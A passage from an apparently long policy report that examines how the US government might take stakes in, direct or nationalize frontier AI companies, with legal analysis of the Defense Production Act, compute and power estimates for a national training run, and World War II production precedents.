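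In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a US sovereign fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) describes the offer as an attempt to ease political pressure over AI's risks and who profits from it.

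Reports conflict on whether Anthropic took part in the talks. Accounts in June listed it among the companies that officials had approached, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that no such talks had occurred. Neither the White House nor the companies appear to have announced an agreement by early December.

None of these plans would necessarily pay for any chips. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, so a 5% stake is worth $50 billion. If the owners donate the shares, the company receives nothing. If the government buys shares from existing investors, the investors get the money. The company can spend the $50 billion on compute only if the government buys newly issued shares. That would pay for just over one gigawatt of data centers.

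A donation of 50% would transfer ten times as much wealth and still add no compute. It might reduce investment, since future investors would expect a smaller share of the profits or worry that the government would demand more later.

### Priority orders and allocation

The powers Hegseth threatened to use are in Title I of the Defense Production Act. Agencies routinely use one of them to give government orders priority, which delays other buyers' orders.

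The act also lets the president make companies accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary for national defense. The government used allocation to ration metals during the Korean War but has barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) draws on Baker's work to assess how these powers would apply to an AI model.

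Whether Anthropic could refuse a government order depends on what the government demands. If it wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that this would be the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without those restrictions, and federal regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording on allocation arguably favors the government.

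Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks more like a new product, and the order might violate the First Amendment if training a model counts as expression. Courts are also skeptical when an agency claims vast powers under ambiguous laws. The Supreme Court recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs on those grounds.

An order to reserve data center capacity for a national project would probably be easier to defend legally than either demand, because cloud companies already sell computing as a service and the act explicitly mentions facilities. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that would be easy to argue for AI chips. Such an order could concentrate a lot of compute in one project, though the government would still have to pay for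 it and would not own the hardware.

Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behavior. The threat also drew criticism from Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes their warning that using the act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it.

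That consensus matters because most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed for about two months in late 2025, and the stopgap bill published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) extends them only to December 11, 2026. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president could still use Title I by declaring a national emergency himself.

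A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would also limit control over civilian distribution of any material to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. That period could still cover an entire fast takeoff.

### A public-private consortium

Companies that share plans or divide up work risk breaking antitrust law. Title VII of the Defense Production Act gives them a legal defense if they do so under a government-approved voluntary agreement. The government used this authority during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

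The president must find that conditions may threaten national defense before consulting companies on such an agreement. Trump made a finding in almost exactly those words on June 11, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. His finding concerned munitions and other military supplies, but a similar one could start negotiations among AI companies.

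Sematech is the best-known precedent in technology. Fourteen American chip companies founded it in 1987 to improve manufacturing, and for several years the government paid about half of its annual budget of roughly $200 million. The members worked together on tools and methods they all needed but kept competing on their products.

AI companies could cooperate on security or safety testing in the same way. They would be much more reluctant to share model weights, their best algorithms or their compute. A consortium that pooled those would be close to a merger, and companies would probably join only if the terms were very generous or the government threatened to compel them.

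### Nationalization and the 1952 steel case

The main legal obstacle to a takeover by presidential order is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 less than two months later that he had no power to do so.

Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion found that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress authorized the seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered letting the president use seizures to resolve labor disputes and decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson added a framework that courts still use, in which a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he acts against its will.

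The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers conceded that he hadn't followed its procedures. Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who seized an AI company today would therefore find it hard to claim that Congress approved.

The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant if its owner refuses certain orders for military supplies, as long as the government pays fair compensation. The law covers "articles or materials", and it is unclear whether that includes an AI model or a cloud service.

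Congress could remove most of these doubts with a new law. During the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railroads under a 1916 act, and Congress then guaranteed their owners an income based on prewar earnings. The government returned the railroads in 1920. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further by giving the government a monopoly on producing nuclear material, but there was hardly any private nuclear industry to take over.

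The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. A company worth $1 trillion would cost about 3% of GDP, and the money would go to its shareholders. The same amount would pay for about 23 gigawatts of new data centers. Buying OpenAI or Anthropic would give the government few chips, since they rent nearly all of theirs.

### Arguments for and against a takeover

Aschenbrenner argues for a government project mainly on security grounds. He doubts that a startup could protect superintelligence from foreign spies or be trusted to control it. A government has counterintelligence agencies, secure sites and the power to prosecute leakers. But it can also use contracts to require much of this security from private companies, and state ownership does not guarantee secrecy. Soviet spies obtained the Manhattan Project's bomb design even though the Army ran the project.

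A second argument is that a single project with a wide lead could delay a dangerous model without worrying that an American competitor would release a similar one. The project would still have to worry about China, and one bad decision would affect the entire national effort.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. Her examples include the congressional commission's 2024 recommendation and Energy Secretary Chris Wright's description of the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". One important difference is that a nuclear weapon kills people when a leader orders its use, whereas AI can cause harm after its release, when large numbers of people misuse it. Gibbons wants to give the US government time to deal with these threats, and a program designed to reach advanced AI first would work against that.

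She does find the analogy useful as a warning about concentrated power. The president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. This similarity supports public oversight but not necessarily a takeover, which could move the same decisions from several executives to one president. The usual proposal for nuclear weapons would require more than one person to approve their first use, and an equivalent for AI would divide authority among the companies, Congress and independent regulators.

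Sanders's proposal is about democratic control as well as money. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects it and milder plans for equity stakes and profit sharing. He thinks that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, and that competition is better at discovering what works. If the aim is to share wealth or reduce risks, he would use broad taxes and general regulations.

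Taxes would meet Trump's stated aim of sharing the profits, but they wouldn't give the public any say in whether a company trains or releases a model. Voting shares could give the public that say, but so could regulation, which would also apply to companies the government didn't own. Regulating without owning shares would also avoid a conflict of interest, because a government that profits from AI as a shareholder may be slower to restrict it.

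Events in 2026 support some of Thierer's concerns about political direction. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began because the company wanted stricter limits on military use than the government did, so state control wouldn't automatically make AI safer. Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that presidents of both parties have used an ever broader definition of national defense to subsidize favored industries (Grabow, 2026, *The Defense Production Act*). Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for supporting government stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists.

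Critics also warn that investors would leave. Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) quotes a prediction that the supply-chain label would make investors doubt whether Anthropic was worth funding. So far, there is little sign that investors are pulling back more widely. In the third quarter of 2026, after the ultimatum, the licensing order and the talk of stakes, the four largest technology companies invested 84% more than a year earlier. But no one had threatened to take their data centers, and investors might react very differently if someone did.

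### How state control could slow development

Security clearances would probably cause the first delay. A top-secret clearance often takes many months. Foreign citizens generally can't get one, and many researchers at American AI companies come from abroad. The government could let people work while it checked their backgrounds, but that would weaken the security that justified the takeover.

Secrecy would also make research less efficient. The Manhattan Project limited what most of its workers knew about the rest of the program, and an AI project that did the same would repeat more experiments and find errors later. The companies already keep many of their methods secret, so the additional loss might be modest. Still, better algorithms currently multiply effective compute by about three each year. If new restrictions halved that progress, measured in orders of magnitude, the project would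 lose 0.24 orders of magnitude of effective compute in a year, which is most of the 0.30 it would gain by doubling its physical compute.

A government could also pause AI development, and many supporters of state control see this power as one of its main benefits. Officials might hold back a model for safety tests, and they would find the delay easier to accept if the project had no close rivals. A six-month pause in training would delay progress by at most six months, and probably by less if chips kept arriving in the meantime.

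The largest delay could come from the loss of private money. If a takeover ended commercial sales, the government would have to replace both the companies' revenue and the capital from investors who expect that revenue to grow. The four companies' planned investment for 2026 equals about a tenth of all federal spending.

If a loss of confidence led these companies to cut their investment by 7%, the reduction would slightly exceed the Pentagon's entire $48.9 billion AI request. A government that wanted faster development would therefore do better to guarantee purchases than to take ownership, unless private investment was already collapsing.

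### What would make a takeover likely

A takeover by legislation would need majorities in both houses of Congress, and probably 60 votes in the Senate. That is hard to imagine without an emergency that people blamed on private control of AI, such as the theft of a very dangerous model, a deadly attack that used one, or evidence that a company had lost control of its own system. A Chinese breakthrough could also create pressure for a national project, but the government could give the companies more money and contracts instead.

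Trump and Sanders both like the idea of public stakes in AI companies, so a law on profit sharing or a sovereign fund has some chance in the new Democratic Congress. Warren and Kim's reaction suggests that Democrats would be much less willing to give this administration new powers to compel companies. The renewal of the Defense Production Act, due by December 11, will show how much of the existing authority they want to keep.

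A president could gain much of this control without Congress if the companies cooperated. They might accept government direction in return for contracts, protection from antitrust law or priority access to power and chips. Court rulings will affect their bargaining position. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, more companies may agree to government direction.

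Aschenbrenner, whose forecast is still the best known, expects a government project by 2027 or 2028. AI 2027 places its joint committee and forced consolidation in late 2027. Both describe a sequence of events without estimating how likely a takeover is. The Pentagon's contract terms, the licensing order and the White House's role in choosing partners are early steps in the direction they describe. Full nationalization by 2028 looks unlikely without an emergency, but Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true because a close partnership between the government and the companies would satisfy it.

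## How large a training run national-project money could buy

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a US project spending the same share of GDP as NASA did in 1966 could carry out a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and 500 times Grok 3's, and they estimated that it would come roughly two years ahead of the trend. They assumed ample money and political support to examine the physical limits, and were not predicting or recommending such a project.

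### Three years at $244 billion

The first calculation assumes spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware. In the first year, a dollar spent on hardware buys 2.2×10¹⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision. That figure improves by 30% a year, so three years of equal spending buy as much computing capacity as 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 years at first-year prices.

**0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2×10¹⁰ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP**

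The 8.64 million seconds equal 100 days, and 0.4 is the utilization. The final 2 converts the result to 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. The multiplication is correct and implies about 17 million H100-equivalents working on one model. However, 1.2×10²⁹ is about 5,700 times GPT-4's compute, not the 10,000 times that Berg and Ho give here.

A 100-day run that ends on December 31, 2027 has to start in late September, so chips that arrive after that are too late. If the project spread its purchases evenly over each year, about an eighth of its compute would come too late for the run, and more if the chips took months to install.

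### The same total from Nvidia's sales

The second calculation starts from the chips that American companies were going to buy anyway. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware in the United States at about $99 billion, using Nvidia's past revenue, the American share of world compute and a four-year chip life. They then extrapolated the growth in Nvidia's sales to estimate further purchases averaging about $230 billion a year. Together, the existing and new hardware comes to 27 million H100-equivalents.

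That is 10 million more than the first calculation gives for a similar budget. Adding the existing $99 billion of hardware to the first calculation, and treating all of the $230 billion as hardware, raises its total to about 23 million, which accounts for a little more than half of the difference.

Berg and Ho write that 27 million chips could perform about 3×10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, but at 40% utilization the total is about 9×10²⁸ FLOP at 16-bit precision and 1.8×10²⁹ at 8-bit. Reaching 3×10²⁹ at 8-bit would take about 160 days, or 65% utilization over 100 days. The headline figure of 2×10²⁹ agrees with the corrected 8-bit result, so the error matters little.

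More importantly, the government adds no chips in the second calculation. Berg and Ho point out that their budget is about what Nvidia's American customers would have spent anyway. The run is so large because one project gets nearly all the country's AI chips and uses them on one model, whereas companies would have divided them among rival developers, customers and experiments. Consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, which Berg and Ho think would bring scaling forward by about a year.

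The project's lead also depends on how fast training compute is assumed to grow without it. Berg and Ho compare their project with an earlier Epoch AI analysis, in which training compute grows fourfold a year. Starting from Grok 3 in early 2025, compute growing at that rate would reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP around August 2029, a little over a year and a half after the project would. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI now reports, it would reach that level around the end of 2028, only one year after the project.

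### Power for a single run

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, or only 274 watts per H100-equivalent. The total is slightly more than the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. They start from an eight-H100 server that draws 10,200 watts, add 10% for cooling and other overhead, and assume that hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient every year. They also list the 40% utilization among their inputs, and their total makes sense only if they multiplied the power by that percentage.

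This is almost certainly a mistake, because a chip waiting for data still draws a lot of power. Without the utilization factor, the method gives about 18.5 gigawatts.

Other estimates support the higher figure. Dean expects data centers to need 750 watts per H100-equivalent for chips produced in 2025, 700 for 2026 and 550 for 2027, so 27 million H100-equivalents would need 15–20 gigawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the 15 million H100-equivalents needed more than 10 gigawatts, or at least 670 watts each.

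The power a project needs depends heavily on the type of chip. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov 2026) gives speeds and power needs that imply about 1,000 watts per H100-equivalent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 390 for their successor, Rubin. Not counting cooling, a project would need about 27 gigawatts if it used only Blackwell chips and 10 or 11 if it used only Rubin chips.

The gas plants already planned for 2027, with 8.8 gigawatts of capacity, would cover about half of the corrected demand of 15–20 gigawatts. Berg and Ho thought these plants could supply the whole project, so their electricity plan would be harder to carry out.

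Their alternative was to enlarge a planned data center site at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, with power from nearby plants. A 7.4-gigawatt site would have taken 2–3% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. A site of 15–20 gigawatts would take 7–11% of Texas's capacity or 22–32% of Pennsylvania's. Texas might be able to supply that much in an emergency, but Pennsylvania would probably have to ration electricity.

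The main difficulty is getting so much power to one place so soon, rather than paying for it. Berg and Ho put the cost of 7.4 gigawatts of gas power at about $8 billion, so even 20 gigawatts would cost only about $22 billion, or 3% of the project's three-year budget. But a run of that size would use at least half of the 20 to 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects for all American AI data centers by late 2027.

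Single sites are also far smaller today. Epoch AI estimates that the data center Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, one of the largest, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power, and that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, going from 700,000 to 27 million H100-equivalents would take about three years.

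The project could instead divide the run among several sites. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes this as less efficient. Still, if utilization fell from 40% to 30%, the project would lose a quarter of its FLOP, which is about two months of growth at recent rates. That loss seems acceptable if it avoids the need for a single 15-gigawatt site.

### The largest runs of 2026

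OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took almost 10²⁷ FLOP to train, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI used a little over 100,000 Blackwell chips. The two figures are compatible, because 100,000 such chips could perform about 1.7×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization.

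Estimates for Anthropic's models are similar but rougher. Nesov puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP and thinks Mythos 5 is probably one of them. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt (2026) first guessed 10²⁷ for an earlier Mythos model, then lowered his guess to 5×10²⁶. Both worked backward from Anthropic's total compute.

A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would use about 200 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's training run. Training compute grew about 50-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, over around four years.

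Training runs have grown more slowly than the supply of chips allowed. The compute used in the largest run grew only about 2.5-fold between Grok 3 and GPT-6 Astra, in roughly a year and a half, while OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2025 alone, according to Epoch AI. Dean had expected the leading company to complete a run of 4×10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026. Companies apparently found better uses for most of their chips than one enormous run. A national project could choose the enormous run instead, but it would give up some of the experiments that improve algorithms.

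### The estimate at late-2026 prices

The budget that Berg and Ho assumed is now about a third of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is about $108 billion of data center sales in three months, compared with $115 billion in the whole fiscal year to January 2025, according to Epoch AI. If American buyers account for three quarters of current sales, they are spending about $320 billion a year on Nvidia hardware, well above the $230 billion average in the second calculation.

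Individual developers may soon match the project's budget as well. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and that figure was quadrupling each year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's spending was tripling each year, from a planned $50 billion in 2026. If those rates lasted, each company would be spending $244 billion a year by around the end of 2027, when Berg and Ho's project would have finished its training run.

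The chips are also arriving earlier than Berg and Ho expected. Epoch AI finds that the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, it would rise from about 15 million H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2026 to about 40 million by the end of the year. If the five largest American owners still have 71% of the total, they would hold about 28 million, slightly more than Berg and Ho expected the whole country to have at the end of 2027. A government that could somehow use all of these chips for one model could reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP without buying any more.

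The next table repeats the budget calculation for a project that starts in 2027, using 0.8% of current GDP and Google's hardware share of 65%. Raising the end-of-2025 performance per dollar by 30% gives 1.3×10¹¹ operations per second per dollar, or about $15,000 per H100-equivalent, which matches Dean's projection for 2027.

| Input or result | Berg and Ho, 2025–2027 | Update, 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|
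| Annual budget | $244 billion | $264 billion |
| Hardware share | 80% | 65% |
| 8-bit operations per second per dollar, first year | 4.4×10¹⁰ | 1.3×10¹¹ |
| H100-equivalents after three years | 17 million | 45 million |
| Training run of 100 days | 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP | 3×10²⁹ FLOP |

The same effort buys two and a half times as much compute, but two years later. If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year from 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2026, they will reach 2.8×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2029 without a national project. An Apollo-sized budget would then buy only an ordinary frontier run.

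The trend might slow, however, because longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks runs could stop getting longer after 2027. Nesov expects initial training runs of only 8×10²⁸ FLOP in 2029 and 2.2×10²⁹ in 2031. The updated project would still be more than a year ahead of his forecast.

### The cost of a two-year lead today

To reach Berg and Ho's original result of 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, a government would now have to buy nearly all the chips within about nine months. At the prices above, this would cost about $690 billion, almost as much as the four companies plan to invest in 2026. Training runs growing 5 times a year would reach the same size in autumn 2029, so the project would again be about two years ahead of that trend.

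A three-year program would have to be much larger, because private training runs would keep growing in the meantime. To be two years ahead at the end of 2029, the government's run would have to be 16 times the size of the largest private run if private runs grow fourfold a year, and 25 times if they grow fivefold.

| Goal | Training run | H100-equivalents | Spending per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
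| Original target, end of 2027 | 2×10²⁹ FLOP | 29 million | $690 billion, for one year | 2.1% |
| Two years ahead at end of 2029, fourfold trend | 2×10³⁰ FLOP | 300 million | $1.8 trillion, for three years | 5.3% |
| Two years ahead at end of 2029, fivefold trend | 7×10³⁰ FLOP | 1 billion | $6.0 trillion, for three years | 18% |

The supply of chips makes these goals harder to reach than their prices suggest. The first goal would take about half of the 60 million H100-equivalents that Dean expects the world to produce in 2027. The last would take more chips than the world would have at the end of 2029, even if the stock kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year and reached about 700 million.

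The project's lead is the same whether its chips add to total production or would otherwise have gone to private companies, but diverting chips would greatly affect everyone else. If the government outbid other buyers for half of a year's production, the companies' training runs would fall behind the trend, and the project would look further ahead than it was.

### War, prices and test runs

Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt the government to start a project, could also cut Nvidia off from the factories that make its chips. On their schedule, a project that received no chips after the first year would have only a quarter of its planned compute. That would be enough for a training run of about 3×10²⁸ FLOP, close to the trend in 2027.

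They also leave out the effect of the project's own orders on prices, but higher prices would set the run back by only months. If chips cost 30% more, the run would shrink by 23%, or about two months of growth at recent rates. If prices doubled, the loss would be about five months.

The time needed for testing is a more serious objection, because money can do little to shorten it. Before a very large run, developers train smaller models to see how results change with scale, and do "derisking" runs to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. Berg and Ho suggest this testing is part of the reason GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected.

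OpenAI met a similar problem in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a newly trained model into a useful one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that scaling up this stage takes a lot of experimentation and high-quality data, and that experiments take longer on larger, newer models. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model instead. A government in a race with China would face similar pressure.

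Suppose a project started in December 2026 from a run of GPT-6 Astra's size and made two intermediate runs on the way to 2×10²⁹ FLOP, each about six times larger than the one before. If each intermediate run took three months to train and another three to study and correct, the final run would start in December 2027 and end the following spring. More chips could shorten the training but not the study. The delay would use up several months of a two-year lead, and a failed run could use up much more.

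The project could also run short of data. Nesov assumes that developers have about 200 trillion unique, usable tokens (pieces of text and other data). A run of 2.2×10²⁹ FLOP would ideally use about 3,000 trillion. He expects developers to compensate by training a larger model and repeating the data about four times, which is less efficient than training on new data.

The resulting model would have about 1.4 quadrillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Nesov estimates that Nvidia's 2027 systems can serve a model of at most about 83 trillion parameters at a reasonable speed, and he expects systems large enough for this one only in 2029. A project that finished such a model at the end of 2027 might have to wait more than a year before it could run many copies efficiently. It could instead train a smaller model, but would get less out of the same compute.

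## How fast wartime industry raised production

To get chips sooner than suppliers plan to deliver them, a national project would have to speed up a whole industry. The US government did this in the Second World War, and American factories delivered 16 times as many military aircraft in 1944 as in 1940. However, the large new factories for combat planes contributed very little before 1943.

### Aircraft, ships and synthetic rubber

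The aircraft figures below come from ibiblio's *Aircraft and Equipment*, a copy of the Army Air Forces' statistics. The figures for Liberty ships (standard cargo ships) and synthetic rubber are approximate.

| Year | Military aircraft | Heavy bombers only | Liberty ships | Synthetic rubber (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 61 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 319 | 2 | 8,000 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2,618 | 540 | 22,000 |
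| 1943 | 85,433 | 9,616 | 1,240 | 230,000 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 16,334 | 720 | 750,000 |

Aircraft output more than tripled in 1941, grew 2.5-fold in 1942 and 1.8-fold in 1943, and then nearly leveled off, partly because the military was already cutting its orders. The early growth came largely from simple planes. Trainers made up almost half of output in 1941 but only 8% in 1944, when factories were building thousands of four-engine bombers. Output by weight grew 45-fold in four years, according to ibiblio's *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official Army Air Forces history. That is an average of 2.6-fold a year.

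President Franklin Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940. Factories first reached that rate in August 1942, 27 months later. At first, production was held up more by manufacturers' objections than by a lack of money. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, reports that Congress appropriated $400 million for 4,000 planes in the summer of 1940, but seven weeks later the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. Manufacturers objected to a new limit on profits and feared that a short emergency would leave them with factories they didn't need. They held out until October, when Congress replaced the limit with a tax on excess profits and let them write off new plants in five years.

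Britain and France ordered thousands of American planes in 1939 and 1940 and paid for some of the factory space to build them. This may have made American aircraft production peak up to a year earlier.

Labor per plane fell quickly once factories were producing in volume. Between January 1943 and January 1944, the labor needed to build a B-17 bomber at Boeing's Seattle plant fell from 35,400 hours to 18,600, and the labor for a P-47 fighter at Republic's Long Island plant fell from 22,200 hours to 9,100. These figures include subcontractors' work but exclude the work of separate modification centers, which made changes to finished planes and employed more than 45,000 people at their peak.

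Liberty ships were slow, simple and nearly identical. Britain ordered 60 similar ships from American yards in December 1940, and the United States announced its own program the next month. The first Liberty ship took about eight months from keel laying to delivery. By 1943 the average was about six weeks, and labor per ship had fallen from more than a million hours to roughly half a million. American merchant ship production rose from about 1 million tons in 1941 to 8 million in 1942 and 19 million in 1943. Liberty ship output fell in 1944 as yards switched to faster, more specialized ships.

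Most Liberty ships came from new yards, which were delivering in volume about 18 months after the program began. New plants can therefore reach volume production quickly when the product is simple. A yard for welded cargo ships needed slipways, cranes and a lot of open ground, but far fewer specialized tools than a bomber factory.

U.S. production of synthetic rubber started from almost nothing. Japan had cut off nearly all of the country's natural rubber by April 1942, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*. The government paid for chemical plants and had private companies run them. Output grew tenfold in 1943 and more than tripled in 1944. The large plants took about a year and a half to go from order to volume production, partly because they competed with warships and aviation fuel refineries for pumps, valves and other equipment. Labor hours per ton of rubber are less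 informative than labor hours per plane, because a chemical plant's output depends mostly on its equipment and raw materials.

### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, was the most ambitious attempt to build aircraft the way carmakers built cars. Ford broke ground on the 3.5-million-square-foot factory in April 1941 and flew its first B-24 in September 1942, according to *Video Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant* from Mac's Motor City Garage. Critics nicknamed the plant "Willit Run?" The next table compares Willow Run's deliveries with those of other bomber plants.

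| Plant and bomber | Plant in 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, Seattle (B-17) | Existing, then expanded | 144 | 1,259 | 2,340 | 2,837 |
| Consolidated, San Diego (B-24) | Existing, then expanded | 169 | 1,123 | 2,345 | 2,450 |
| North American, Kansas City (B-25) | Not yet built | 0 | 435 | 1,701 | 3,012 |
| Consolidated, Fort Worth (B-24) | Not yet built | 0 | 9 | 1,123 | 1,611 |
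| Ford, Willow Run (B-24) | Not yet built | 0 | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 |

In 1942, the two expanded plants delivered nearly 2,400 heavy bombers and Willow Run delivered 24, but by 1944 Willow Run was well ahead of both. The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant* reports that the plant was building a bomber every 63 minutes by March 1944, 35 months after groundbreaking. Total American aircraft production peaked that same month.

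Willow Run's official total of 6,792 bombers leaves out the planes it shipped as kits for assembly in Tulsa and Fort Worth, according to The Henry Ford museum's *B-24 Bomber in Flight, Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944*. The museum's total of 8,685 appears to include them.

Ford had trouble adapting car-making methods to aircraft and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had expected. The B-24's design also kept changing. The Army released eight changes between September 1940 and December 1941, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*, and later ones sometimes halted production. Housing the workers was also difficult. By June 1942 Ford's B-24 plant employed more than 22,000 people but had not yet delivered a bomber.

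Other new plants had similar delays. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the combat-plane factories authorized after June 1940 had delivered a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. The government signed contracts for four bomber assembly plants in early 1941. Almost two years later, they were running at 20% of capacity or less.

### Where the growth came from

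ibiblio's chapter concludes that new production techniques contributed more than any other factor to the growth in aircraft output. Its own estimates suggest otherwise. Between 1940 and 1944, floor space grew about 12-fold, the workforce about 16-fold and output by weight 45-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, the larger workforce accounts for nearly three quarters of the growth in output, and higher output per worker for the rest.

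Many of the new workers had been unemployed or outside the paid workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944) puts employment in the industry at no more than 100,000 in January 1940 and about 2.1 million in late 1943. It also reports that output per worker, measured by weight, rose more than fourfold from January 1941 to May 1944. This gain is larger than the other estimates imply, probably because factories in early 1941 were hiring people well before finishing the planes they worked on.

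Factories were underused as well. Before the war, most aircraft plants ran little more than one shift a day. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) reports that the typical plant's use of its round-the-clock capacity peaked at 52% at the end of 1942, compared with about 35% in peacetime. Longer running hours could therefore raise output by about half. Employees' hours fell from nearly 50 a week in 1942 to about 45 in 1943 while production was still rising, so this source of growth was soon exhausted.

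Carmakers were slow to convert to war production because they were reluctant to give up a profitable civilian market and aircraft companies did not want to create new competitors. Conversion became much easier after the government stopped civilian car production in early 1942, but carmakers often still needed new buildings and tools. Chrysler's Dodge division ran a new engine plant in Chicago with 6.4 million square feet, about as much floor space as the whole aircraft engine industry had at the start of 1941. The carmakers' managers, suppliers and experience with mass production were at least as useful as their existing factories.

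Conversion was fastest when the new work closely resembled the old. In 1941 an American general saw how many changes the British had to make to American planes, and the Army then asked airlines to make similar changes in their maintenance shops. The first modification center opened in January 1942, and there were twelve by July.

The government paid for 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants from 1940 to 1945. It owned most of the new factories and leased them to companies. Ilzetzki finds that investment in buildings took about nine months to become usable floor space. Since new bomber plants took two years or more to reach volume production, most of the delay must have come from causes such as tooling, design changes, materials and training.

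Management was one of the scarcest resources. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 at the end of 1943. They had to promote or recruit thousands of managers, many of whom had never run anything so large. By 1943 the country had more aircraft plants than it needed, yet deliveries were usually behind schedule. One plant in New Orleans cost over $23 million and produced only two planes.

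Standard designs let factories use unskilled workers and specialized tools. Before the war, skilled mechanics assembled each plane in one place and adjusted the parts as they went. Manufacturers wanted the military to freeze its designs so that they could set up assembly lines, but pilots needed better guns, armor and radios as the enemy improved. As a compromise, factories kept making a basic model and the modification centers adapted it. Standard parts also made it easier to divide the work, and subcontractors produced about 30% of airframe weight during the war.

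### The dispute over learning by doing

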